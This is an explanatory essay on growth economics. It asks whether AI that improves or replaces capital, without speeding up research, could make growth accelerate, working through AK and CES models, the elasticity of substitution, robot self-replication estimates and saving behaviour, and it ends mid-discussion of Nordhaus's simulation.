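# Can AI that improves only capital, and not research, make economic growth accelerate?

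## What does it mean for AI to augment capital but not technology?

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones (2026) describes this rate as stable in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Economists explain growth with models, small systems of equations that link a country's output to its machines, workers and technology. They have been adding artificial intelligence to these models for about a decade, and in some versions the growth rate rises every year.

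AI can make economic growth accelerate by doing research, because better technology produces better AI, which finds still better technology. In some economic models, though, AI does no research. It makes machines more productive, or lets them take over work that people now do on farms and in factories and offices, while new technology arrives at the same pace as before. Whether this narrower kind of AI could make growth accelerate is harder to say than it looks, partly because people mean different things by the question.

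### Output, capital and labour

Output, Y, is the total value of what an economy makes in a year. Capital, K, is the stock of inputs that the economy has produced, such as buildings, lorries and computers. Labour, L, is the amount of work that people do. A country can add to its capital by using some of its output to build machines instead of consuming it, but it has no comparable way to turn output into more workers.

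Let s be the saving rate, the share of output that goes into new capital, and let δ (delta) be depreciation, the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. Then the yearly change in capital is

change in K = sY − δK,

and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth rate of K = s × (Y/K) − δ.

If an economy with output of 100 and capital of 300 saves 24 per cent of its output and loses 6 per cent of its capital each year, it adds 24 units of capital and loses 18, so its capital grows by 2 per cent. Its ratio of capital to output is close to the postwar American ratio, which *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) puts at 2.89.

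In the formula for capital growth, the saving rate cannot exceed one and depreciation cannot fall below zero, so saving more or reducing depreciation can raise the growth rate of capital only by a limited amount. For that growth rate to rise without limit, output per unit of capital (Y/K) must also rise without limit.

What determines Y/K is the production function, the rule that turns inputs into output:

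Y = F(AK, BL).

A is capital-augmenting technology, so if A doubles, every machine does the work of two. B is labour-augmenting technology and does the same for workers. Growth models usually assume that F has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, and diminishing returns to either input alone. Some models also multiply output by a term Z, neutral productivity. With constant returns, a 10 per cent rise in Z has the same effect as a 10 per cent rise in both A and B, so Z can often be left out. Notation varies between papers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), for example, uses B for capital-augmenting technology and A for labour-augmenting technology.

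One more number describes how readily capital and labour replace each other. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The standard formula that holds it constant, the CES production function, is

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is infinite, ρ equals one and the formula becomes Y = AK + BL. Machines and workers are then interchangeable, and an economy could run on either. When σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like excavators and drivers, so an excavator without a driver adds nothing to output. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when σ is above one and gross complements when it is below one. When σ equals one, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output varies with K^α L^(1−α) and capital always earns the same share α of income.

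### Three things AI might do

AI could make machines better at what they already do. A warehouse whose robots take shorter routes moves more boxes with the same robots, so A goes up while K stays the same. People still do the jobs they did before.

AI could also let capital do work that previously only people could do. A haulage firm with a self-driving lorry, for example, no longer needs a driver for it. In the equations, this changes F, the way inputs combine, and the simplest way to represent it is a higher σ. Economists call this the automation of production. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call the new input "artificial labour" and explain that it behaves like labour in production and like capital in accumulation. Self-driving systems do a driver's work, but a firm can buy more of them. Edhan and Hellman's model gives artificial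 labour its own symbol, but most growth models include it in K because what matters for growth is that investment can expand it.

AI could also speed up the discovery of new technology by designing experiments, proving theorems or writing the next generation of software. This automation of research makes A, B and Z grow faster. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the field, contrasts automating research, which lets machines improve themselves, with automating production, which lets them replicate themselves.

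Capital-only AI includes better machines and automated production, but not automated research. The phrase "but not technology" can mislead because economists count A as technology, so an AI that raises A has changed technology in their sense. A capital-only model holds the process of discovery constant.

The distinction between better machines and automated production is also less clear than the warehouse and lorry examples suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models an economy whose output requires many different tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. Automating more of those tasks has the same effect on output as raising B, which augments labour, and lowering A, which augments capital. The existing capital is spread over more tasks, while workers concentrate on the few that remain and so supply more labour to each. Automation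 can therefore look labour-augmenting in aggregate, even though it sounds capital-augmenting, and A is not the same as the quality of machines as an engineer would measure it.

### Two readings of "capital only"

Suppose that AI does no research. There is still an ambiguity, and the answer depends on how one settles it.

We can model this case by holding the level of technology, A, fixed. AI may have raised A once, perhaps enormously, and may have automated every job in the economy. After that, the economy adds machines each year, but a machine built in 2060 does the same work per unit of investment as one built in 2040.

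A model can also let A keep rising. Engineers have been improving machines for two centuries, and the capital-only assumption allows this to continue as long as AI doesn't speed up discovery. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, made this choice in his 2021 work on the conditions for an economic "singularity." *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) compares its own model with his and notes that he has the productivity of capital grow at a constant exponential rate set outside the model.

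Trammell and Korinek show why the choice matters using an economy in which machines substitute perfectly for workers, so A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is fixed, the number of machines grows by the same factor every year, but if A rises, it might double in one year and triple in the next.

"AI will make capital more productive" could mean that A jumps once or that it keeps rising indefinitely. A single jump, however large, belongs with the case where A is fixed.

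### Growth that is fast and growth that accelerates

Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate. At 2 per cent a year, an economy doubles every 35 years, and the yearly additions get larger while the rate stays the same. If AI raised growth from 2 to 20 per cent and held it there, the doubling time would fall to under four years. That would be a larger transformation than any on record, but growth would still be exponential because the rate would be constant.

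Super-exponential growth means that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The increase can be mild, since a rate might rise from 2 per cent towards a ceiling of 3 per cent and never pass it. Where there is no ceiling, Aghion and colleagues define two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The table gives an invented example of each of these three cases, all starting at 2 per cent. The figures are instantaneous growth rates, in per cent per year.

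| Year | Exponential | Type I explosion | Type II explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 2 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 45 | 2 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 49 | 2 | 10.9 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 11.3 | infinite |
| 60 | 2 | 16 | – |

In the Type I column, the growth rate doubles every 20 years, so it eventually passes any given number but stays finite in every year. In the Type II column, the growth rate is proportional to output. Each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 25 years, then 12½, then 6¼, and so on, so infinitely many occur within 50 years. Aghion and colleagues solve the general case. If a quantity X grows by X^(1+φ) per year, with φ above zero, it exceeds every finite number before the date 1/(φX₀^φ), where X₀ is its starting value. With φ = 1 and X₀ = 0.02,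 that date is year 50.

A real economy would hit some limit that the equation omits before output became infinite, so a Type II result is best read as a prediction of very fast growth, after which the model stops being usable. Early growth rates would also reveal little about which economy is heading for a singularity, since the table shows the Type I economy growing faster than the one that is for the first 35 years.

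### Why growth in rich countries has been steady

None of these possibilities appears in the long-run historical record. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the regularities that growth theorists have tried to reproduce ever since. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates, the return on capital is steady, the ratio of capital to output shows no trend, and capital and labour each take a stable share of income. Kaldor also noted that growth rates differ considerably between countries, a point that later writers often omit. In the formula above, his facts mean that Y/K stays constant.

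Kaldor offered no data of his own, so Herrendorf and colleagues checked his claims against American and British figures for the postwar decades up to 2017. They conclude that constant trends are a reasonable first description, with exceptions. American output per worker grew by 1.8 per cent a year over the whole period, but growth slowed from 2.7 per cent a year in 1947–67 to 1.1 per cent in 2007–17. Workers' share of American income has also fallen since 1990.

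Electrification, the combustion engine, the transistor and the internet all fall within Jones's 150 years, yet he observes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that apparently none of them changed the long-run American growth rate. The same post suggests that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 per cent. Growth has not always been this steady. Charles Jones and Paul Romer, in a list of facts reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, note that growth in population and in income per person accelerated over thousands of years, from almost nothing to modern rates.

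The usual explanation for the steadiness starts from σ, which most estimates put below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many studies that estimates it at about 0.3 and recent papers that estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. With σ that low, there are soon too few people to work with the machines.

Suppose that in the economy with output of 100 and capital of 300, σ is 0.5 and effective capital AK and effective labour BL both start at 200. The CES formula then gives output of 100. If neither A nor B improves, capital at first grows by 2 per cent a year. But each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before, so Y/K falls from one third towards one quarter, where the 24 per cent of output that people save only replaces the capital that wears out. Growth stops there, with capital at 500 and output at 125. Doubling A once would raise that final output to about 163, but growth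 would still stop. If instead B rises by 2 per cent a year and A stays constant, effective labour keeps pace with capital, Y/K remains at one third, and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for as long as B does.

This is why lasting growth has needed labour-augmenting technology, which Trammell and Korinek say has grown at about 2 per cent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's explanation of why inventors would develop it. Capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so profitable inventions tend to be those that augment labour, the scarce input.

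A theorem that the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 makes the point general. *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Jones and Scrimgeour, 2004) restates it more clearly: if output per worker grows at a constant rate, while capital and labour each keep a constant share of income above zero, then technical progress must be equivalent to growth in B alone. *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem* (Casey and Horii, 2023) explains why. Capital is built from saved output, so on a steady path it grows at the same rate as output. With constant returns, effective capital (AK) and effective labour (BL) must also grow at that rate. K already does, so A must stay constant, but L grows more slowly, so B must grow to make up the difference. Cobb–Douglas production, where σ equals one, does allow A to grow, but any rise in A can then be rewritten as a rise in B, so the theorem still holds.

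The theorem implies that if AI makes A rise for ever and σ is not one, steady growth with stable income shares cannot last. It does not show whether the growth rate or the income shares would stop being constant.

Machines have been getting better, and Casey and Horii show that the price of American investment goods, especially equipment, has fallen relative to that of consumer goods for at least half a century. Economists usually interpret this as a rising A, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that output, consumption, investment and capital per head all grew at roughly the same rate from 1960 to 2020. They have proposed several explanations. *Balanced growth despite Uzawa* (*American Economic Review*, 2017) reconciles the evidence by letting people choose how much schooling to get and assuming that machines complement schooling more than raw labour. Casey and Horii add another input,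 such as land or energy. Jones and Tonetti look at how automation affects A. Better computers raise it, but spreading capital over newly automated tasks lowers it. They find that the second effect was stronger in the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, when A fell by 1.0 per cent a year while B rose by 2.3 per cent.

Those figures are inferred from productivity and income-share data on the assumption that markets are competitive, so the estimated decline in A could be off. If it is even roughly right, the last seventy years are a poor test of how growth responds to a rising A, because A did not rise in the aggregate.

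Uzawa's theorem also requires labour's share to stay above zero. Jones and Scrimgeour say they include this condition mainly to exclude the "AK" economy, in which output is proportional to capital and workers are no bottleneck. An economy whose machines can do all the work is an AK economy.

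## Would growth accelerate if machines could do all the work?

Suppose that machines can do every job that people do. In the production function σ is then infinite, and output becomes

Y = AK + BL.

The haulage firm can now do without workers, and so can the firms that build its lorries, mine the ore and repair the engines. Growth is harder to sustain when machines replace workers less easily, but the extreme case shows most clearly where growth comes from once labour is no longer scarce.

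### Growth with machines that never improve

Start with A and B fixed, so AI has automated every job and technology then stands still. Putting this output into the formula for capital growth gives

growth rate of K = sA + s(BL/K) − δ.

The middle term is the part of investment that comes out of workers' output. Workers produce the same amount every year while the stock of machines grows, so this term shrinks towards zero and the growth rate settles at

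sA − δ.

Output growth eventually settles at the same rate. It is slightly faster at first, while workers' output still funds a noticeable share of the new machines. So automating everything may make growth jump once, but with A fixed, growth does not keep accelerating.

This is still a large change from an economy in which machines need people, where capital stopped growing because each new machine had fewer workers to go with it. When machines can do all the work, a new excavator needs no driver, so the millionth excavator adds as much output as the first. Y/K therefore never falls below A, and saving alone can keep the economy growing without new technology.

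The one condition is that sA must exceed δ. Otherwise machines wear out faster than the savings from their own output can replace them, and if B is fixed too, growth stops. With a saving rate of 25 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, A must exceed 0.2, so a machine must produce more than a fifth of its own value each year.

### Growth with machines that keep improving

Now let A rise at a constant rate g. Once machines produce nearly everything, output is simply AK, and its growth rate is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of K:

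growth rate of Y = g + sA − δ.

Aghion and colleagues derive this expression in their first example of a growth explosion, in which all tasks become automated at some date and technology keeps improving as before. Better machines produce more, which adds g to growth directly. They also make the economy better at producing more machines, which adds the sA term. This term grows without limit because A does.

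This is a Type I explosion. Starting from K₀ and A₀, the capital stock after t years is

K = K₀ × exp[(sA₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1) − δt].

This is an exponential inside an exponential, so it becomes enormous, but it is finite for every t. A Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, needs a growth rate that rises with output. In the AK economy the growth rate depends on A, and a larger economy does not improve its machines faster. If A rises by 2 per cent a year, sA takes 35 years to double whatever the economy's size.

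### A worked example

This example uses a saving rate of 25 per cent, depreciation of 5 per cent and an A of one third, which is close to what a unit of American capital produces today. In it, full automation happens in year 0 and leaves A unchanged. The numbers below are illustrative calculations from the two formulas, not a published forecast. Growth rates are instantaneous, in per cent per year.

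| Years since full automation | Growth, A fixed | Growth, A rising 2% a year | Output, A fixed (year 0 = 1) | Output, A rising (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | 3.3 | 14 | 3.2 | 24 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 31 | 10 | 41,000 |

With A fixed, growth is 3.3 per cent a year once machines do every job. That is faster than the long-run American rate of 2 per cent but not explosive, so full automation need not raise growth dramatically if capital productivity and saving rates stay at today's levels.

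The acceleration comes entirely from the rise in A, and it takes a long time to show. In year 0, an improving A adds only two percentage points to growth. By year 70 it still adds those two points directly, but the sA term has grown from 8 points to 34.

Trammell and Korinek describe a much stronger effect from automating production, with a dramatic rise in the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions. They allow for an exception where people save very little or A is so low that capital replicates slowly. An A of one third, with a quarter of output saved, is close to that exception. If AI also made a one-time improvement that tripled the productivity of machines, A would be 1, and growth would rise to 20 per cent a year and stay there.

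The saving rate affects when growth accelerates more than whether it does. Because s and A enter the formula only as a product, halving the saving rate has the same effect on growth as halving A, so the economy would reach each growth rate 35 years later. To prevent the acceleration, the saving rate would have to keep falling indefinitely, as fast as A rises.

### How quickly could machines copy themselves?

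A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so if A is one third, a machine takes three years to build a copy of itself. If all machines only built more machines, the stock would grow by 28 per cent a year after wear and double in about two and a half years. The economy in the worked example takes 21 years to double because it consumes three quarters of what it makes. So an economy can grow much more slowly than its machines could copy themselves if all output were reinvested.

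Several researchers have estimated the copying rate, and most of their estimates are close to a year. The crudest method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supposes that a $30,000 humanoid robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Working around the clock, the robot earns back its price in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar calculation, in which a robot yields 200 per cent a year and pays for itself in less than six months.

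A payback time of six weeks does not mean that the number of robots would double every six weeks. The price of a robot today covers the use of an existing factory, but doubling the number of robots would eventually require doubling the number of factories, steel mills and power stations. Each robot would also earn less as robots became common, because its labour is worth $30 an hour only while human labour is scarce.

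Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, includes the cost of factories in its estimate of how quickly robots pay for themselves. It starts with a robot that costs $100,000, does the work of six American manual workers and so pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, raises the payback time to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one year.

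Forethought also makes an estimate that doesn't depend on robots' wages. American manufacturing produces a little under half the value of its physical capital each year, so factories that built only factories would take about two years to double. Running them day and night under better management might halve that time. The note's final estimate is less precise than either calculation, putting the first doubling time on the order of a few years rather than months or decades.

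Binder's own estimate is the most detailed. The American government publishes input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, and tables of the equipment each industry holds. Binder uses these to calculate how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to make more steel, machinery and electricity. He then applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can expand if it reinvests everything. He sets out the calculation in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adding one complication at a time. The table gives growth in per cent per year, and each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

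| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 61 | 138 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 56 | 126 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 51 | 120 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 45 | 95 |
| Some output consumed | 23 | 57 |

The bottom row corresponds to doubling times of three years and a little over one year. Binder holds technology fixed, apart from whatever is needed to automate the work, so these estimates assume a constant A.

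The 61 per cent figure is much higher than the 28 per cent that an A of one third allows, mostly because the two economies own different kinds of capital. One third is an average over all American capital, including houses, shops and schools, which do nothing to build machines. Binder's fastest-growing economy consists largely of construction, machinery and metals, and machinery alone goes from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent. This describes a machine-building sector growing as fast as it can, and a country that also wanted houses and schools would have a lower A.

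For the same reason, today's economy could not start growing at that rate even if AI could do every job tomorrow. According to the second part of the series, the transition would be slow at first because the economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In his essay, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the next. He measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. Income in the national accounts would therefore not double every year even if the quantity of steel and robots did.

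Binder thinks the true rate would be higher than his baseline, because American factories developed around human workers paid human wages. In the third part, producers can drop offices and other human comforts, choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less capital. These changes cut the doubling time to four to eight months, though he describes them as a grab bag, some more uncertain than others.

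Readers of the series questioned whether the world could double its output of advanced computer chips every year, given how long chip factories take to build. Binder replies that chips make up too small a share of the capital to hold back the rest, but he says he has not investigated the question in detail. This seems to me one of the weaker points of the calculation, because even a small industry can hold back the others.

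Current robot production is a useful check on how fast machines could copy themselves, though people still run the factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They put little weight on that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, at 570,000 a year, doubles only about every eight years. A new robot factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. These figures are consistent with a copying time of one or two years, but a copying time of months looks optimistic unless machines can also build factories much faster.

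These estimates concern how fast growth would be, and none of them implies that growth would accelerate if A stayed constant. Forethought says that the growth rate of robots stays the same if robot technology does, and doubles if robots become twice as easy to make.

### Would people keep saving?

A reader of Binder's series asked who, in an economy that doubles every month, "is buying a car every other day?" Most of the output of a fast-growing AK economy is machinery that firms buy to make more machinery, so growth does not require consumers who want that many cars. But somebody has to prefer owning more machines next year to consuming more now. If people grew rich and stopped saving, the saving rate s would fall, and growth would fall with it.

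Full automation would greatly raise the return on saving. In the worked example, capital earns all of output, so its return is 33 per cent a year, or 28 per cent after depreciation. If capital earned only a third of output, as in a typical economy today, the return after depreciation would be about 6 per cent. Economists cannot tell from theory alone whether people would save more or less in response, because a higher return makes each unit saved more valuable but also lets people reach a given standard of living in retirement with less saving.

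Trammell and Korinek answer with a standard condition for a person who plans ahead, the Euler equation. Someone who divides spending sensibly between now and later will choose

growth rate of consumption = (return on saving − impatience) / η.

Impatience is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as the person gets richer. Someone twice as rich values an extra pound half as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

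Trammell and Korinek leave out depreciation, so the return on saving in an AK economy is A. If A rises at a constant rate and η is constant, the equation implies that planned consumption grows faster and faster. Consumption can keep accelerating only if people save enough for output to accelerate too. So the saving rate may fall as the return rises, but not fast enough to stop the acceleration.

When the return on saving is high compared with impatience, the long-run saving rate is roughly 1/η. Binder cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2, and the average response in a survey of more than 200 economists is 1.35. These figures imply that people would eventually save at least half of output. In the worked example with A fixed, a saving rate of one half would raise growth from 3.3 per cent to nearly 12. The modest result above therefore depends on people still saving at today's rate when the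 return on saving is more than four times as high.

The argument fails if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. To hold consumption growth constant while A doubles every 35 years, η would have to double every 35 years too. Some utility functions that economists use have this property. In exponential utility, for example, η is proportional to consumption. The Euler equation then implies that consumption growth settles at the growth rate of A, 2 per cent, however productive the machines become. People would be so close to having everything they want that even very high interest rates would not persuade them to save enough for growth to accelerate.

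Nobody has observed how people save at a hundred times today's incomes, so there is no direct evidence that η is constant in the range where it matters. Still, the objection holds only if people become satiated without limit. If they were content with a very high income only for a while, growth would still accelerate, but later.

### When only workers save

The Euler equation describes someone who owns capital and looks ahead indefinitely. Several economists have asked what happens when the people who own the machines are not the people who save. In their overlapping-generations models, people work and save when young, then live off their savings when old and leave nothing behind. All saving therefore comes out of wages, and automation can reduce wages.

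Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, assume that machines replace young, unskilled workers and complement older, skilled ones. In their numerical example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive, and the wage of the young immediately falls from 5.10 to 2.53. The young then save less, so the next generation inherits fewer machines and acquires fewer skills, and its wages are lower too. Total output still ends up higher, but every generation loses except the one that was old when the machines improved.

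*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) describes an economy whose technology is closer to that of an AK economy. Robots produce goods, including more robots, without any labour, and they compete with traditional firms that use machines and workers. This technology would allow the economy to grow for ever, but in the simplest version of the model it does not. Young people's savings pay for the robots, and they save a fixed share of their wages, which do not rise with the number of robots.

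When robots improve, investors move money out of the machines that people work with and into robots, so wages fall, and saving falls with them. Sachs and colleagues study a one-time improvement. If robots instead improve steadily, and machines earn a third of income in the traditional firms, their equations imply that output ends up growing only half as fast as robot productivity. A rising A therefore gives slow and steady growth here, whereas it gave a Type I explosion above.

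Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) reach a similarly bleak conclusion in *Robots Are Us*. They find that, under certain conditions, smart machines leave workers unable to buy what the machines produce and everyone worse off in the long run.

These are counterexamples to the claim that full automation must bring fast growth. They show that fast growth also requires someone to reinvest the income from machines. But their result depends on the assumption that the owners of capital never do. Sachs and colleagues acknowledge that a change in labour's share of income is unlikely to have major effects if the saver is a single, infinitely lived consumer. They also find that a tax on retirees' capital income, paid to the young, would leave every generation better off. And if people also want goods that only humans can make, cheap robot goods can raise demand for human work, which raises wages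 and saving. Beyond some level of robot productivity, the economy may then grow indefinitely.

The evidence on who saves also counts against them. According to Trammell and Korinek, the economists Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna pointed out in 2018 that people who live mainly off wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly off capital. If that stayed true, automation would raise the saving rate by moving income towards the people who save more.

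Restoring the AK result takes little reinvestment. If owners save a constant share of their income from machines, capital grows at a rate of at least that share times A, minus δ, whatever happens to wages. When A rises without limit, so does this minimum. Owners don't all have to save the same share. Binder gives the example of two countries of equal size whose machines could grow at 80 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. Similarly, the firms and families that reinvest the most come to own most of the capital, so the saving rate of the whole economy moves towards theirs.

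Edhan and Hellman study the period before machines can do everything, when the economy still depends partly on workers' saving. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain the existing machines and pay for further automation. Before breakaway, rapid automation can undermine itself, because it reduces the wages that help to finance it. After breakaway, automation no longer needs workers' saving, even if people still do some of the work.

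In their model, automating one more task affects this balance through total output and the division of income. Artificial labour belongs to the part of the economy that finances automation, so a shift of income towards it can bring breakaway closer even when the extra automation lowers output. A larger stock of artificial labour raises workers' total income when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that ordinary capital earns, and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1/α. If α is one third, the threshold is 3.

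Edhan and Hellman assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income rather than estimating it, so their paper doesn't show how near a real economy is to breakaway. They also don't examine whether growth accelerates afterwards. In the AK economy, where machines earn all the income and no tasks remain to automate, their condition requires only that sA cover δ. An economy that meets this requirement with a fixed A can keep growing at a constant rate. If A keeps rising, the economy exceeds the requirement by more every year.

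## How easily must machines replace workers for growth to accelerate?

In the AK economy, machines can do every job. Most real machines need people to run, repair or direct them, but they can still make growth accelerate as long as the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one and A keeps rising. If σ is only slightly above one, the acceleration can take about a century to arrive, even when machines improve by 10 per cent a year.

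The effect of σ is easiest to see if the number of workers, L, and their productivity, B, stay constant and only A rises.

### Growth depends on the capital share

With L and B constant, output grows only because effective capital, AK, grows. In a competitive economy, capital's share of income shows how strongly output responds. If capital earns a third of income, 1 per cent more effective capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent. So

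growth rate of Y = capital share × (growth rate of A + growth rate of K).

In an example economy, capital earns a third of income and Y/K is one third. People save 25 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and A rises by 10 per cent a year. Capital initially grows by 3.3 per cent a year, so output grows by a third of 13.3 per cent (the growth of A plus the growth of capital), or 4.4 per cent, whatever the value of σ.

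After that, σ matters because it determines whether the capital share rises or falls. The capital share in the CES formula is (AK/Y)^ρ, and AK/Y rises over time because effective capital grows faster than output. The share therefore falls towards zero if σ is below one, which makes ρ negative, and rises towards one if σ is above one, which makes ρ positive. In *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, De La Grandville and Solow (2016) call this the standard proposition about σ and the distribution of income, which states that the faster-growing input gains income share when σ is above one and loses it when σ is below one.

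The table shows the same economy under three values of σ. The figures are instantaneous growth rates in per cent per year, calculated from the CES formula for illustration.

| Year | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 70 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 54 |

After ten years, the economy whose growth will eventually explode is growing only one percentage point faster than the one whose growth will settle at 5 per cent. An ordinary boom could easily hide a difference of that size.

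### Below one, output has a ceiling

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the CES formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/(AK) + 1/(BL)).

As machines improve, 1/(AK) shrinks towards zero and output rises towards BL but can never exceed it. The labour share in this case is Y/(BL), which starts at two thirds, so BL is 1.5 times the starting level of output. Infinitely productive capital would therefore raise output by only 50 per cent.

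Output gets most of the way to its ceiling quickly. After 20 years, machine productivity, A, has risen more than sevenfold and output is 44 per cent higher, so all further improvements in machines together can add only a few per cent more. If every excavator needs a driver, making excavators dig a thousand times faster soon leaves the number of drivers as the only limit on how much the economy can dig.

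For other values of σ below one, the ceiling is

(1 / (1 − capital share))^(σ/(1−σ))

times the starting level of output. Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression to answer a related question: how much richer would a country be if AI did some set of tasks with infinite productivity? Their σ measures substitution between tasks, not between capital and labour, and the share is the fraction of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. When σ is 0.5 the exponent is one, so the result is simply 1/(1 − share).

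Their first example is software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, infinite software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, making the country, as Jones puts it, just 2 per cent richer. The gain would be 0.9 per cent with σ at 0.3 and 6 per cent with σ at 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much output would rise if AI automated half of all paid work, which they use as a stand-in for cognitive work. That work accounts for about a third of GDP, the same as capital's share in the example above, so with σ at 0.5 the gain is again 50 per cent. With σ at 0.3 the gain is less than a fifth, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples.

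The software figure is the value of having unlimited amounts of what software does now, with the rest of the economy unchanged. But software that cost nothing could also take over tasks that people do now, and then 2 per cent would be the wrong share to put in the formula. The calculation is good evidence that abundance in one small part of the economy does little by itself, but much weaker evidence about AI that spreads to other parts.

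Computing power has become abundant, but its effects have been modest. Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

The ceiling also depends heavily on how far σ is below one. With a capital share of one third, the ceiling is 1.5 times today's output when σ is 0.5, 38 times when σ is 0.9 and more than 2,000 times when σ is 0.95. With σ at 0.95, an economy could grow for generations before the limit became noticeable.

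### At one, growth is faster but steady

When σ equals one, the capital share stays at α for ever. On a steady path capital grows as fast as output, so the growth formula becomes

growth rate of Y = α × (growth rate of A + growth rate of Y),

which gives

growth rate of Y = (α / (1 − α)) × growth rate of A.

If α is one third and A rises by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 5 per cent a year. Output rises without limit, but its growth rate stays constant.

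The 5 per cent is the sum of a series of effects. Machines that are 10 per cent better raise output by 3.3 per cent. People save part of the extra output, so the capital stock also grows by 3.3 per cent, which raises output by a further 1.1 per cent. The next round adds 0.4 per cent, and so on. Each round is a third the size of the one before because capital earns a third of income, so the total converges.

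If capital earned nine tenths of income, each round would be nine tenths as strong as the last, and the same 10 per cent improvement would give growth of 90 per cent a year. If capital earned all income, the rounds would never weaken and their sum would be infinite. Capital's share of income moves towards 100 per cent whenever σ is above one.

### Above one, capital can sustain growth alone

When σ is above one, an economy can produce output without workers, though workers still add to it. In the CES formula, ρ is then positive, so as capital accumulates, the labour term becomes negligible beside the capital term and Y approaches AK. Output per unit of capital falls as capital per worker rises, but it never falls below A, which makes lasting growth possible.

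Economists knew about the floor long before they wrote about AI. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model is famous for showing why growth from saving alone runs out, but it also includes a case in which that growth continues. *The 1956 contribution by Robert Solow*, an essay on the model, explains that the production function, the saving rate and labour force growth are enough to determine whether income per person would grow for ever.

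In a chapter of *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004), John Pitchford worked through the possible values of σ in a model where technology never improves and capital does not wear out. When σ is above one and people save enough relative to the growth of the labour force, income per worker rises forever. A higher saving rate then permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in the usual Cobb–Douglas model it raises only the level of income. Pitchford notes that Solow had considered a σ of 2.

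Pitchford finds that his economy keeps growing, but at a rate that falls towards a long-run minimum. With depreciation included, this minimum is sA − δ, the growth rate of the AK economy. A high σ lets growth continue without better technology, and a rising A makes it accelerate.

### Nordhaus's simulation

William Nordhaus combines the two in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), a draft of the article he published in 2021. The two inputs in his model are "information capital", which improves at a constant, rapid rate, and "labour", which includes everything else and grows slowly or not at all. People save a constant share of output.

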